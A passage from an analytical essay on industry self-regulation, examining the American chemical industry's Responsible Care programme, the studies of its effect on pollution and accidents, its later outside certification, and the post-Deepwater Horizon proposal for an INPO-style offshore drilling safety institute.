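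Each year a company assessed its own progress on the codes, and its chief executive signed the assessment and sent it to the association. Members had to report some progress but could "move at the pace that's right for them", as one of the association's publications put it. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, compared this to letting people grade their own exam papers. The American programme's slogan was "Don't trust us, track us", but outsiders had little to track apart from the emissions figures that companies already had to give the government.

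The chief executive's signature may still have been useful, because it obliged a senior person to look at the subject once a year. But in a 1995 survey by the association, which Moffet and colleagues cite, 35% of the industry's employees did not know what Responsible Care was.

### Peer pressure without names

The association considered embarrassment its best means of influence, an approach one board member described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It held thousands of meetings a year at which members could discuss their problems, and chief executives of leading companies used quarterly regional meetings to press those who had fallen behind.

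Embarrassment works best when people know who is doing badly. But at first, according to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, only a consultant who added up the members' reports knew how each company was doing. Chief executives at regional meetings had to rely on what their colleagues chose to admit.

The association gradually became stricter. In 1996 its board set the end of 1999 as the deadline for members to put every practice in place, and began giving the names of laggards to one of its committees, whose members and staff then contacted the companies. From 1998 each member had to set at least one performance goal and report publicly on its progress. In June 2000 the board decided to rank its 191 members on some aspects of the codes and send the ranking to all of them. This resembled INPO's ranking of nuclear plants, but it came more than a decade after the programme began. A low rank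 was also probably less embarrassing when dozens of other companies ranked low too.

Members could also invite an outside team to check their management systems from 1994, and about half had done so by July 2000. The team looked at whether a company had a plan for dealing with a spill, say, but not at whether the plan worked. The company owned the team's report and decided who could read it. (The association did not require outside certification until after 2001.)

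The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes. Nash found that it had never done so, although some companies had reportedly resigned under pressure to improve. Such resignations make the association look better without making the industry safer, and the public would still blame all chemical companies for an accident at one that had left.

Antitrust law limited the penalties the association could impose, but it also had other reasons to be lenient. It depended on its members' dues, and its main business was lobbying. A company that disliked the pressure could leave and still benefit from many of the laws and exemptions it won. Lobbying also damaged the programme's credibility. Moffet and colleagues report that in 1993 an official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) complained that the association's attacks on regulations sometimes seemed inconsistent with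 Responsible Care. INPO avoids this problem by not lobbying.

Gunningham suggests that many companies that hold back may be willing to pay their share, but only if they are confident that their competitors will too. He calls this an assurance problem, and it is a more generous explanation than free-riding. In the invented industry described earlier, a firm gains by skimping whatever the others do, so only a penalty will make it spend. A firm that only wants assurance needs proof that others are spending the money, but Responsible Care provided neither that proof nor a penalty.

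Small companies had the most reason to hold back. They often had old plants that were expensive to clean up, no famous name to protect and no spare money. In Australia, which introduced its own version of the programme in 1989, an association representing many smaller companies pulled out, partly because of the cost. An industry source there told Gunningham that companies would "drop it like a hot brick" once they realised how expensive it was.

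### Which companies belonged

King and Lenox studied which companies belonged to the American programme and whether members reduced their pollution faster than other companies. They could compare the two groups because many chemical companies stayed out of the association, whereas every nuclear utility joined INPO. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, including 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members were mostly large and owned about a third of the plants.

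The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, to which American factories above a certain size must report their releases of listed chemicals. Some chemicals are far more dangerous per pound than others, so King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They based each weight on how much of the chemical a company could spill before it had to tell the government. This threshold is 1 pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for relatively harmless ones such as isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of the most toxic chemicals counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

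Big plants emit more than small ones, and a plant making synthetic fibres emits more than one bottling industrial gases. To allow for this, King and Lenox estimated what a typical plant of a given size would emit in each sector and year:

E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²

Here s is the plant's size, based on its number of employees, and α, β₁ and β₂ are estimated separately for each sector and year. A plant's relative emissions score is its actual emissions minus E*, standardised. A positive score means the plant emits more than expected for its size and sector. A firm's score is the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants counting for more.

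In 1990, members were more likely than other firms to be large (a coefficient of 0.244), to concentrate on chemicals (0.468) and to have a well-known name (1.235). King and Lenox measured how well known a name was by asking business students whether they recognised it. Members also tended to operate in dirtier sectors (0.448) and to be dirtier than similar firms in the same sector (0.237). All five coefficients are statistically significant at the 1% level or better, but their sizes are not comparable because the variables have different units.

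King and Lenox think the large, well-known companies joined because they had the most to lose from the industry's poor reputation. They see the fact that heavily polluting companies also joined as evidence of adverse selection.

But the 1990 figures are weaker evidence of this than they look, because most members had not chosen to join Responsible Care. They already belonged to the trade association when it adopted the programme, and they stayed. In the data for a later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 89% of the yearly records for member plants are for plants whose owners had belonged to the association in 1988 and 1989. The 1990 figures therefore mostly show which companies had wanted a trade association to lobby for them.

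Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 chose the programme, so they are a better test of whether it attracted polluters. They too were dirtier than comparable firms that stayed out, but the coefficient is about half as large (0.128) and significant only at the 5% level. Firms that left in those years were also dirtier than non-members (0.198). If the programme had been attracting polluters, its membership should have become dirtier over time, but King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving. Members may also have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more fully.

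### Did members cut pollution faster?

King and Lenox measured the effect of membership on firms and on individual plants, using two kinds of model for each. One compares members with non-members, after allowing for differences in size, sector, fame and existing emissions. The other, called a fixed-effects model, compares each firm or plant with itself at other times, which removes the effect of any lasting, unmeasured differences between members and non-members.

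The table's second column gives the effect of membership on a firm's or plant's yearly improvement relative to its sector from 1990 to 1996. A negative number means members improved more slowly than non-members. The remaining columns concern the yearly percentage cut in total emissions and how much larger that cut was in 1990–96 than in 1987–89.

| Model | Effect on relative improvement (standard error) | Faster cuts after 1990: non-members | Faster cuts after 1990: members | Difference |
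|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms, members against non-members | −0.045 (0.014) | 10.8 points | 1.7 points | −9.1 points |
| Firms, each against itself | −0.070 (0.040) | 11.9 points | 1.1 points | −10.8 points |
| Plants, members against non-members | −0.021 (0.008) | 13.1 points | 5.7 points | −7.4 points |
| Plants, each against itself | −0.009 (0.021) | 19.3 points | 10.7 points | −8.6 points |

Members improved more slowly in all four models of relative improvement, but the difference is statistically significant only in the two that compare them with non-members. The effect is also small, since a coefficient of −0.045 is about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but more confident that it did not help.

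The fixed-effects results for relative improvement are less informative than they seem, because they depend on the few firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996 and hardly at all on the founding members, which never left. They show that a firm's relative improvement did not change much when it joined or left.

The figures for total emissions don't have this weakness, because they compare the founding members before and after the programme began. In these figures, the difference between members and non-members is statistically significant in all four models. King and Lenox conclude that members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while the rest of the industry sped up. This is roughly true for firms, but the plant figures suggest that members' plants also sped up, though by less.

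King and Lenox suggest that non-members may have done better because the programme turned the attention of campaigners and regulators towards companies outside it. Alternatively, members may have already made the easy cuts before 1990, leaving the rest of the industry to catch up. With only three years of earlier data, it is hard to tell. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members were reducing theirs too.

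### A second study of pollution

Comparing members with non-members is misleading if the two groups would have behaved differently anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger try to correct for this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working paper covering 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms between 1988 and 2001. Their main measure is toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also had doubts about King and Lenox's data. King and Lenox had calculated the size of plants in earlier years from production figures that the plants reported, but companies filled in this part of the form in different ways. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report 0.8, 8 or 80. Errors like these could hide a real effect, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used yearly employee numbers for each plant instead.

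The correction relies on firms joining on behalf of all their plants at once. If political pressure in New Jersey forces Dow to clean up a plant there, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, since it already has to do some of the work. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana, so if the Louisiana plant becomes cleaner, membership is a plausible cause. Economists call this kind of pressure an instrument, because it affects whether the Louisiana plant is in the programme but should not otherwise affect that plant's pollution.

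This approach cannot work for a firm with a single plant, so for the full sample the researchers used other instruments. These were the firm's membership in the previous year, its membership of the trade association before Responsible Care existed, and the share of other plants in the same sub-industry that took part. They are less convincing. A company that joined the association in the 1980s because it was a heavy polluter and needed a lobbyist may still have had trouble reducing its pollution in the 1990s. Statistical tests did not reject the instruments, but such tests cannot prove them valid.

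Without the correction, membership is associated with roughly 24% more pollution per employee. With it, the figure falls to 5% (standard error 3 percentage points), which is not statistically different from zero. The plausible range is from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Most of the apparent harm was therefore due to the kind of firm that belonged, which supports the idea that members had more difficulty cutting their pollution than other firms.

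The working paper is often associated with a different figure, an increase of 7–9%. Its summary attributes this to "several specifications", but the figure comes from versions that divide the years into blocks. In one, members polluted 7% more up to 1995, and in another, 9% more in both 1990–92 and 1999–2001. These three estimates are significant only at the 10% level, and those for the other blocks, from 2% to 5%, are not significant even at that level. The estimates also give no sign that naming laggards to the board's committee from 1996 made members cleaner, since the one for 1999–2001 is as high as any.

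The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), gives higher figures. It estimates that membership raised a plant's total toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, equal to about four years of the average decline across all plants, which was 4% a year. The working paper's figures measure pollution per employee, so they are not directly comparable with the 15.9%. But the published estimate for pollution per employee is 15.1%, so the change of measure explains little of the difference.

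The larger sample probably explains some of the difference between the two estimates. The published study covers 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms over the same years, 543 more plants than the working paper. The choice of model could matter as much. The working paper's main equation controls for a plant's pollution in the previous year, so its 5% estimate is the effect within a single year, and a lasting effect could build up to more. When the researchers dropped that control and compared each plant with itself over time, the estimate rose to 11% but was still not statistically significant.

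The estimate can go from 5% to 15% with changes of this kind, so it does not reliably measure how much harm the programme did. But neither version shows that membership reduced pollution on average, and King and Lenox, using different methods, found no such reduction either. The evidence against a large benefit is therefore much stronger than the evidence of harm.

The effect of membership also varied from plant to plant. In the working paper, the dirtier a plant had been, the more favourable the effect, perhaps because the worst plants had the most to learn from other members. But few of them gained much. The researchers could be reasonably confident that membership reduced pollution in only 77 of their yearly records of member plants, compared with 2,459 in which it increased pollution. Cleaner plants tended to do worse as members, possibly because of moral hazard.

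There is some evidence that Responsible Care benefited its members. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to the others after a major crisis in the industry, and less after the industry had set up the programme. But this protection also gave members less reason to police one another.

### Fewer accidents?

Pollution prevention was only one of six codes, and a programme created after Bhopal might have done more to prevent accidents. The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, examined this separately in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, also describe the study. It covers 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms from 1988 to 2001, and 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least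 three in hospital.

Members' plants had more of these accidents than other plants, 1.59 a year for every 100 plants compared with 1.12. But members might have run more dangerous plants, so the researchers again looked for something that encouraged firms to join without affecting their accidents. They chose the share of hazardous air pollutants in a firm's toxic releases. Federal law required companies to control these pollutants whether or not they joined, so a firm that emitted a lot of them would find it cheaper to meet Responsible Care's pollution code. The equipment that burns or absorbs such gases has little to do with the guards and pressure controls that prevent accidents.

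After this correction, the result reverses. The researchers estimate that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69%. For accidents connected with the programme's codes or with leaks, fires and explosions, the reduction is 86%. They found no significant effect on fatal accidents, but only about 100 of these occurred.

This is the best evidence that Responsible Care achieved something, but it is fragile. The results are significant only at the 10% level. They also depend on one instrument, which would be invalid if managers who had to install new pollution controls took the opportunity to make their plants safer in other ways.

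The size of the effect is also hard to believe. The model implies that members would have had about 340 accidents over the period without the programme. They had about 126, and all the plants in the study together had 304. The model also puts members' yearly accident rate without the programme at 6.7% for leaks, fires, explosions and accidents connected with the codes, but at only 4.3% for accidents of every kind. The second rate cannot be lower than the first, because it covers all the same accidents and more. The programme may well have prevented some accidents, but the estimated 69% reduction deserves little confidence.

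The programme's effect on accidents, if real, did not extend to emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think this is because companies have a stronger financial incentive to prevent accidents. An accident causes about $26 million in property damage on average and exposes the owner to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Managers can often prevent accidents cheaply by paying more attention to safety, and their workers have an obvious interest in helping. Cutting emissions may mean redesigning a production process or buying expensive equipment, and companies gained little from cutting emissions of some chemicals in the inventory because those chemicals were not regulated.

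A company that has neglected something in its own interest may only need a reminder, and Responsible Care provided reminders through plants' audits of their own safety, the chief executive's signature and the quarterly meetings. The two sets of results are therefore consistent with the view that advice and peer pressure correct oversights but don't stop free-riding. Another possible explanation is that managers cared more about accidents after Bhopal.

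The accidents in the study mostly injured people at work, and they were frequent enough to measure. A release that kills thousands of people living nearby is so rare that no study of this kind could show whether Responsible Care made one less likely. The operating record of American reactors has the same limitation.

### Programmes that expelled members

In 2003, Lenox and Nash compared four trade associations' programmes to see whether the threat of expulsion keeps dirtier firms out. Their sample had more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. As Lenox summarises the results, dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that did not attract dirtier firms had a history of expelling members that broke the rules, and the others had no such history.

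This fits the theory well, since a polluter gains little from joining a programme that will soon expel it. But the comparison covers only four programmes, and Lenox and Nash only speculate that expulsion explains the difference. The programmes differed in other ways too. Textile makers could belong to their association without joining its environmental programme, and the roughly one-third that joined tended to supply clothing brands that had their own environmental codes. Chemical makers had to join the programme to belong to their association. The comparison also looks at which firms join, not whether they improve after joining.

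The chemical industry had a nearby example of a trade body that expelled members. In 1991 the National Association of Chemical Distributors, which represents companies that store and deliver chemicals, started a programme modelled on Responsible Care. In 1992 it suspended several members that had missed the deadline for their first self-assessment, all of which later complied and rejoined. It expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to let an outside firm review their environmental policies. After members voted in 1998 for compulsory inspections by an outside firm, it expelled nine more that refused them.

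The distributors were stricter largely because their suppliers were watching them. Responsible Care required chemical makers to check how distributors handled their products, and the makers seem to have taken this more seriously than some of their other duties. Nash describes a study of 16 mid-sized members of Responsible Care. Some said the programme had changed little inside their own plants, but all 16 demanded more of their distributors than before, and a handful had dropped distributors that fell short. The distributors faced a different inspection from every supplier and preferred a single one that all suppliers would accept.

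When Nash was writing, nobody had tested whether the distributors' programme made them safer. But expulsion was a more serious threat to distributors than to chemical makers, because a distributor that lost its membership might also lose its suppliers. A chemical maker that left its association mainly lost advice, contacts and a say in lobbying.

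## Responsible Care since 2002: outside certification and published results

The chemical makers followed their distributors in June 2002, when the American Chemistry Council made outside audits compulsory. It also decided to publish each company's results. The audit requirement took effect in 2005. Every member had to complete a first round of audits by the end of 2007 and has had to renew its certification every three years since.

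### Why the association gave up on self-assessment

Phillips, who ran Responsible Care for the association, explained in the magazine Quality Digest in 2006 why the programme had changed. Because the law had tightened, only 25% of what Responsible Care asked for in 2002 went beyond legal requirements, down from 87% in 1988. Members' performance had stopped improving in some areas, and outsiders gave the programme little credit and wanted independent oversight.

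In 1992 campaigners from the Public Interest Research Group tested Responsible Care's openness by phoning 192 plants in the programme and asking nine questions about policies that members were supposed to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% of the plants responded, and only 17% of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

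Some customers also wanted better proof. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their direct suppliers to get certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The association tried to persuade the carmakers that Responsible Care was as good, but Ford insisted on an independent audit, according to Nash.

Members argued fiercely about the change. No other national association running Responsible Care required certification, and the American industry was in a downturn. Some members feared that the programme would become a paperwork exercise and lose its ethical purpose. Others pointed out that nobody had shown that management systems improve performance, an objection that looks stronger now.

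The association had 191 members in 2000 and a little over 120 in 2006. Phillips doesn't explain the drop. Some companies may have left to avoid the audits, but mergers and the downturn could also account for it. Membership has since recovered to more than 150.

### What the auditors check, and who pays them

Every member must run a management system, meaning a set of procedures for finding risks, dealing with them and checking that the procedures work. Members can use the association's own version or RC14001, which adds Responsible Care's requirements to ISO 14001 so that one audit covers both.

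The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Management System Technical Specification* (2019) requires a company to rank its risks, set goals with deadlines, train its staff, prepare for emergencies and look for the root causes of accidents. Its senior managers must review the system periodically. But the company decides what to measure, how to measure it and what counts as good performance. A 2023 version added several clauses about leadership, and the audit firm DQS has used it for all its audits since January 2024.

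Auditors read records, watch people at work and interview employees to check whether the company follows the specification and its own rules, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Illustrating Progress & Performance*. They must also tell the company if its results are inconsistent with its targets, but no particular level of pollution or number of accidents means failure. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) also says that certification requires a process for setting and meeting environmental goals but doesn't specify what the goals should be. A plant with rising emissions could presumably pass if its managers had noticed the problem and had a plan to correct it.

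The company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. SAI Global's *Sector Specific Scheme Requirements ISO RC14001/RCMS* (2018) describes how the client of one audit firm selects the firm, signs a contract and gets an account manager to look after the business relationship. A strict auditor therefore risks losing a customer. Nuclear utilities also pay for INPO's inspections, but they can't switch to a more lenient inspector.

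The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an independent body, provides some protection against this by approving and monitoring the audit firms. ANAB's *RCMS Approval Program and Audit Service Providers* lists nine approved firms. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the monitoring works.

Auditors visit only a sample of a company's plants. Once they have audited the minimum number, the association treats the whole company as having met its obligation for that three-year cycle, although unvisited plants get no recognition of their own. Under the association's version, a company can also decline yearly follow-up audits. It then receives a statement that its system met the requirements on the date of issue, which does not cover the following three years.

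### What happens to a member that fails

The main consequence of failing an audit is that the company must resolve the failings before SAI Global issues a certificate. The association refers companies that don't fulfil their audit obligations to its "governance process", but doesn't state in its public summary of the audits what penalties this can lead to.

The rules for partner companies are clearer. Partners are businesses such as hauliers and warehouses that can't join the association but take on the same Responsible Care duties as members. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Partnership Program Application* (2021) explains that the association first works with a partner that falls short, and removes it from the programme if it doesn't take corrective action. The association tracks its members' compliance in the same way, so it probably treats members that fall short similarly.

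The American Chemistry Council may never have expelled a member for failing to comply with Responsible Care. In June 2012, 21 state legislators asked it to expel Albemarle, Chemtura and ICL Industrial Products, the main manufacturers of brominated flame retardants, for behaviour the legislators considered unethical (SEJ, *Legislators Urge ACC To Expel Flame Retardant Firms*). Li and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the association had still never expelled a member for failing to comply. Vidovic and colleagues wrote the same in 2013, but their source dates from 2000, so the evidence may be older than the publication dates suggest. No suspension or removal since 2014 appears to be public, but the association may have dealt with some cases quietly, and members can resign before they are expelled.

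### Results by company

Publishing results broke with the past more than certification did, because through the 1990s members had not even seen each other's performance. Companies began reporting under the new system in about 2004. Anyone can now look up a member's figures for the past three years, including its accidental releases, in the American Chemistry Council's *Individual Member Company Performance Reporting*.

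In this respect Responsible Care is more open than INPO, which keeps its grades secret. But the association has discouraged people from using the figures to compare companies. According to Bulk Transporter's *ACC launches performance data Web*, it warned when the website opened that such comparisons could be misleading because companies differ so much in size, products and equipment. The warning is reasonable, since a company with dozens of plants will have more leaks than a company with one, but it also gives poor performers an excuse. The association could have adjusted the figures for size and type of plant, much as King and Lenox did for emissions, and published a ranking.

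Members supply the figures themselves, and the association says it does not verify them. The association also refused, despite repeated calls and emails, to give Li and colleagues the membership lists for 2002 to 2004 that they needed to study the effect of certification.

### Did certification help?

Chemical companies outside the association did not have to get certified, so researchers can use their plants as a comparison group and apply difference-in-differences, as Hausman did to reactor sales. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

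y = δD + βX + c + λ + ε

Here y is a plant's emissions or accidents in a given year. D is 1 for members' plants from 2005 onwards and 0 otherwise. X covers measurable influences such as earlier government inspections, c covers permanent differences between plants, λ covers whatever affected all plants that year, and ε is what remains unexplained. δ is the effect of certification and should be negative if audits helped.

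Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, applied this method to 1,136 plants owned by 566 firms between 1996 and 2010. They found no statistically significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. The result did not change when they allowed for the possibility that the firms that chose to join were already safer or more dangerous than others.

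But serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a useful improvement. In the 2014 draft's larger sample of 1,460 plants, only 150 accidents in 16 years killed a worker or put several in hospital, about 55 of them at members' plants. At that rate, members would have had about 20 in the six years after certification became compulsory. If the audits had prevented a quarter of these, there would have been only about five fewer accidents, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

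Emissions are a better test because plants release something every year. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants over the same period and again found no discernible effect on average. According to their 2013 draft, members' plants emitted more than other plants throughout. Emissions fell in both groups, and certification did not significantly change the rate of decline at members' plants.

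Neither study is conclusive. Companies knew from 2002 that the audits were coming, and any improvements they made while preparing would count as happening before certification. Both studies also lacked membership records for those three years. But members showed no further progress even by 2010. Since companies started publishing their results at about the same time, the studies are some evidence that publication and audits together achieved little. They can't show what later versions of the programme have achieved.

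The emissions result is surprising because the association modelled its certification on ISO 14001, which has a better record. Vidovic and colleagues describe two careful studies, by Potoski and Prakash and by Toffel, in which plants certified under ISO 14001 cut their emissions more than other plants. This may be because most of those plants volunteered. A manager who asks for an audit may be more willing to act on it than one whose trade association requires it.

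For accidents, Li and colleagues suggest that plants already had good reasons to follow safety rules, so auditors added no pressure. They also estimated the effect of membership itself between 1995 and 2010 and found no significant reduction in members' accidents, even though an earlier estimate, from a similar model, had put the reduction at 69%. The programme may have helped only in its early years, other companies may have caught up, or the earlier estimate may have been wrong.

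### What the association reports

The American Chemistry Council's account is much more positive. Its *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports that members' injury rate is down 26% since 2017 and their most serious class of accidental releases is down 24%. Of these releases, 88% scored 3 or less on a severity scale that runs to 135.

Without a comparison group, these trends show that members improved, but not whether they improved more than other chemical companies. Progress has also been uneven. Members' injury rate fell from 0.74 to 0.64 per 100 employees in 2023, according to 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program*, and that year accounted for most of the decline since 2017.

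The environmental figures are harder to follow because the measures change. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reported a 45% fall in sulphur oxide emissions since 2017. The 2025 edition reported a 39% fall in their intensity, the amount released relative to output. Intensity can fall while total emissions rise, so readers can't use the two figures to work out how emissions changed between editions. The 2024 edition reported a 2% rise in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, with 14% more plants reporting them, and the 2025 edition reported a 6% fall.

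The American Chemistry Council reports that, as of 2024, its members' worker safety record was more than four times better than that of American manufacturing and almost three times better than that of the chemical industry overall. These figures don't show that Responsible Care caused the difference. Members may be bigger or more automated, or may have been safer before they joined, and the council doesn't adjust for any of this.

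The comparison also seems to conflict with the 2014 draft by Li and colleagues, in which members' plants had serious accidents more often than other plants (0.81 a year per 100 plants, compared with 0.64). The two results can both be true because members' plants tend to be larger, so they could have fewer injuries per worker and still have more accidents per plant. The two comparisons also cover different periods, and most recordable injuries are far less serious than the accidents in the draft.

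A plant with a low injury rate can still have a rare disaster. In November 2014 nearly 24,000 pounds of methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, escaped at a plant in La Porte, Texas, and four workers died. The plant belonged to DuPont, one of the association's best-known members. The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, blamed a flawed design and inadequate safeguards. It also found weaknesses in the plant's safety management, including its audits and how it corrected problems. Certification is supposed to catch these failings. One accident can't prove that certification usually misses them, but this one shows that membership did not guarantee a working safety system.

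### How far towards INPO?

Members' duties in 2026 are similar to those in 2005. According to the American Chemistry Council, companies sign the guiding principles, run a management system, undergo outside audits, report their results and follow three codes, on process safety, product safety and security. ANAB says the council is revising its requirements for the audit programme.

These rules are a real improvement on letting companies assess themselves, but the inspections are much less frequent than INPO's. The association reports more than 2,000 audits at members' plants since 2004, and says nearly 1,200 plants are subject to them. If both figures cover the same plants, each plant has been audited about once every 13 years on average. INPO evaluates every nuclear plant about every two years. The association's total may leave out some follow-up visits, but there would have to be a great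 many of them to close the gap.

A certificate also gives less information than one of INPO's grades, because it looks the same whether the company passed easily or only just. Readers could have used the published results to rank companies, but the association warned against comparing them, which made that less likely.

The biggest difference from INPO's system is still what a poorly performing company stands to lose. Responsible Care's published requirements don't give insurers or regulators the roles they have in INPO's system. Chris Jahn, the association's chief executive, told 3E that an accident at any chemical company gives the industry "a black eye", whether or not the company is a member. That is a good reason to want power over every firm, but the association's strongest penalty is to expel a firm from membership.

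Even if customers insisted on certification, expulsion might not hurt a company more than it did in the 1990s. According to Phillips, any organisation can get an RC14001 certificate, whether or not it belongs to the association. A company that left would lose the right to use the Responsible Care name, but it could keep showing customers its certificate.

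## Offshore oil after Deepwater Horizon: an attempt to copy the nuclear institute

On 20 April 2010 a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. Eleven people died on the rig, the Deepwater Horizon, and an estimated 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped, according to the National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023). President Obama appointed a commission to work out how to prevent another spill. It looked at INPO and Responsible Care, and took INPO as its main model for a new safety body in the oil industry. The industry created such a body, the Center for Offshore Safety, but gave it few of INPO's powers.

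### Why the commission looked to INPO

The accident had hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. The government suspended deepwater exploratory drilling, and insurance premiums for deepwater rigs rose by up to 50%, according to early reports. The heads of ExxonMobil and of Shell's American business testified to the commission in November 2010. Its co-chair, Reilly (2010), called both companies' safety systems impressive, but said their rigs had been idle that summer because of other companies' performance. He wanted to learn from an institute that "polices the laggards".

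The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, denied that the whole industry had a problem. Van Ryan (2011), in *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*, quotes an API director who accused the Oil Spill Commission of "casting doubt on an entire industry based on its review of a single incident". But the commission had looked at more than one incident. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its January 2011 report, lists 79 accidents between 1996 and 2009 in which companies lost control of a well in the Gulf. It also reports that, from 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both.

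BP had a poor safety record elsewhere. An explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and a year later one of its Alaskan pipelines leaked about 212,000 gallons of oil. Yet BP reported that injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999, and its drilling record in the Gulf was reportedly excellent. Investigators of the Texas City explosion found that managers had concentrated on injuries to individual workers and neglected the risk of a major accident. INPO's inspectors watch people work and question their managers, so they would have had a better chance of noticing this neglect than anyone reading the injury figures. But they can miss such problems too, as they did at Davis-Besse.

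In August 2010 the commission heard from James Ellis, then INPO's president, and Zack Pate, who had written the letter about Peach Bottom. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that Ellis stressed INPO's aim of excellence rather than compliance, the personal involvement of chief executives, and INPO's ability to apply pressure and sanctions. Ellis said that in its first 15 years INPO had persuaded some companies to shut plants down or delay starting them until they had fixed particular safety problems.

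Michael Morris, who ran a utility that belonged to INPO, told Claims Journal that when INPO's chief executive calls, "you call him back immediately". He thought that if drillers had had a similar institute, they would have shared lessons about well pressure long before the BP accident.

The Oil Spill Commission was in some ways too optimistic about peer pressure. It wrote that INPO's concerns had prompted the NRC to shut Peach Bottom, but the NRC acted on reports from outside engineers at the plant. It also credited informal pressure with the success of Responsible Care, although King and Lenox had found a decade earlier that the programme did not make its members cut pollution faster.

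Even so, the commission wanted government regulation as well as self-regulation. It pointed to a federal programme, begun in 2004, that had let big investment banks assess their own risks. The government judged it a failure and ended it during the 2008 financial crisis. Reilly said he wanted a body like INPO "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). The commission therefore recommended an industry safety institute alongside stricter federal rules and an independent government safety authority.

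### What the institute was supposed to look like

The Oil Spill Commission insisted that API should not run the institute. API wrote many of the industry's technical standards, which the government often adopted as regulations, but it also lobbied against rules that would cost its members money. An industry representative told the commission that API's safety standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every operator could easily reach. API had also spent years resisting a rule requiring every operator to run a safety management system. The government imposed the rule after the blowout.

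The institute would have its own inspectors and borrow others from member companies, as INPO does. Companies would share what they learned and might have to report their audit scores to their directors and insurers. They would also make their contractors follow the institute's rules. Because there were too many drilling operations to inspect at once, the institute would start with the riskiest.

The commission also noted that the government could make membership a condition of drilling. The oil under the American seabed belongs to the public, and companies need a lease to extract it. Under such a rule, a company that lost its membership could have lost access to the oil, which would have been at least as serious as a nuclear utility losing its insurance.

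### How drilling differs from nuclear power

INPO oversees a limited number of fixed plants that use a few well-known designs. Drilling rigs move, the rock differs from well to well, and companies keep introducing new equipment. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, told the commission that his industry could learn from INPO's principles, but seemed to doubt that it could copy every part of the model.

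Oil companies also compete directly. The head of the federal drilling regulator warned that they might not want inspectors from other companies to see confidential technology. Companies also feared that working together on safety could expose them to antitrust claims. The industry is more fragmented than nuclear power, with global companies operating alongside small independent producers. The Oil Spill Commission did not think this ruled out an institute, since nuclear utilities had reportedly been much less united before Three Mile Island than afterwards.

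The number of contractors makes inspection harder still. BP was in charge of the well, but Transocean operated the rig and supplied most of the people on it, and Halliburton prepared the cement meant to seal the well. The cement had repeatedly failed Halliburton's own laboratory tests. An institute that inspected only BP could have missed this. The National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2016) counted about 75 operators, 17 drilling contractors and more than 1,000 other contractors and subcontractors in the Gulf. By comparison, INPO had 26 member utilities when the commission studied it.

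The two industries also differed in their insurance, although the commission discussed this separately. NEIL, the nuclear utilities' mutual insurer, required its customers to be active members of INPO or to show that they had equivalent oversight. The commission described nothing like this in offshore drilling. The largest oil companies could cover their own losses, so higher premiums would not have worried them much. Small ones could not have paid for a disaster on the scale of BP's, which cost tens of billions of dollars. The law did not require any company to show that it could pay for such a disaster, and in many cases it capped liability for damages at $75 million, though the cap did not apply to clean-up costs or where the company had broken federal safety rules. A small driller could therefore leave much of the cost of a disaster to others.

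### What the industry built

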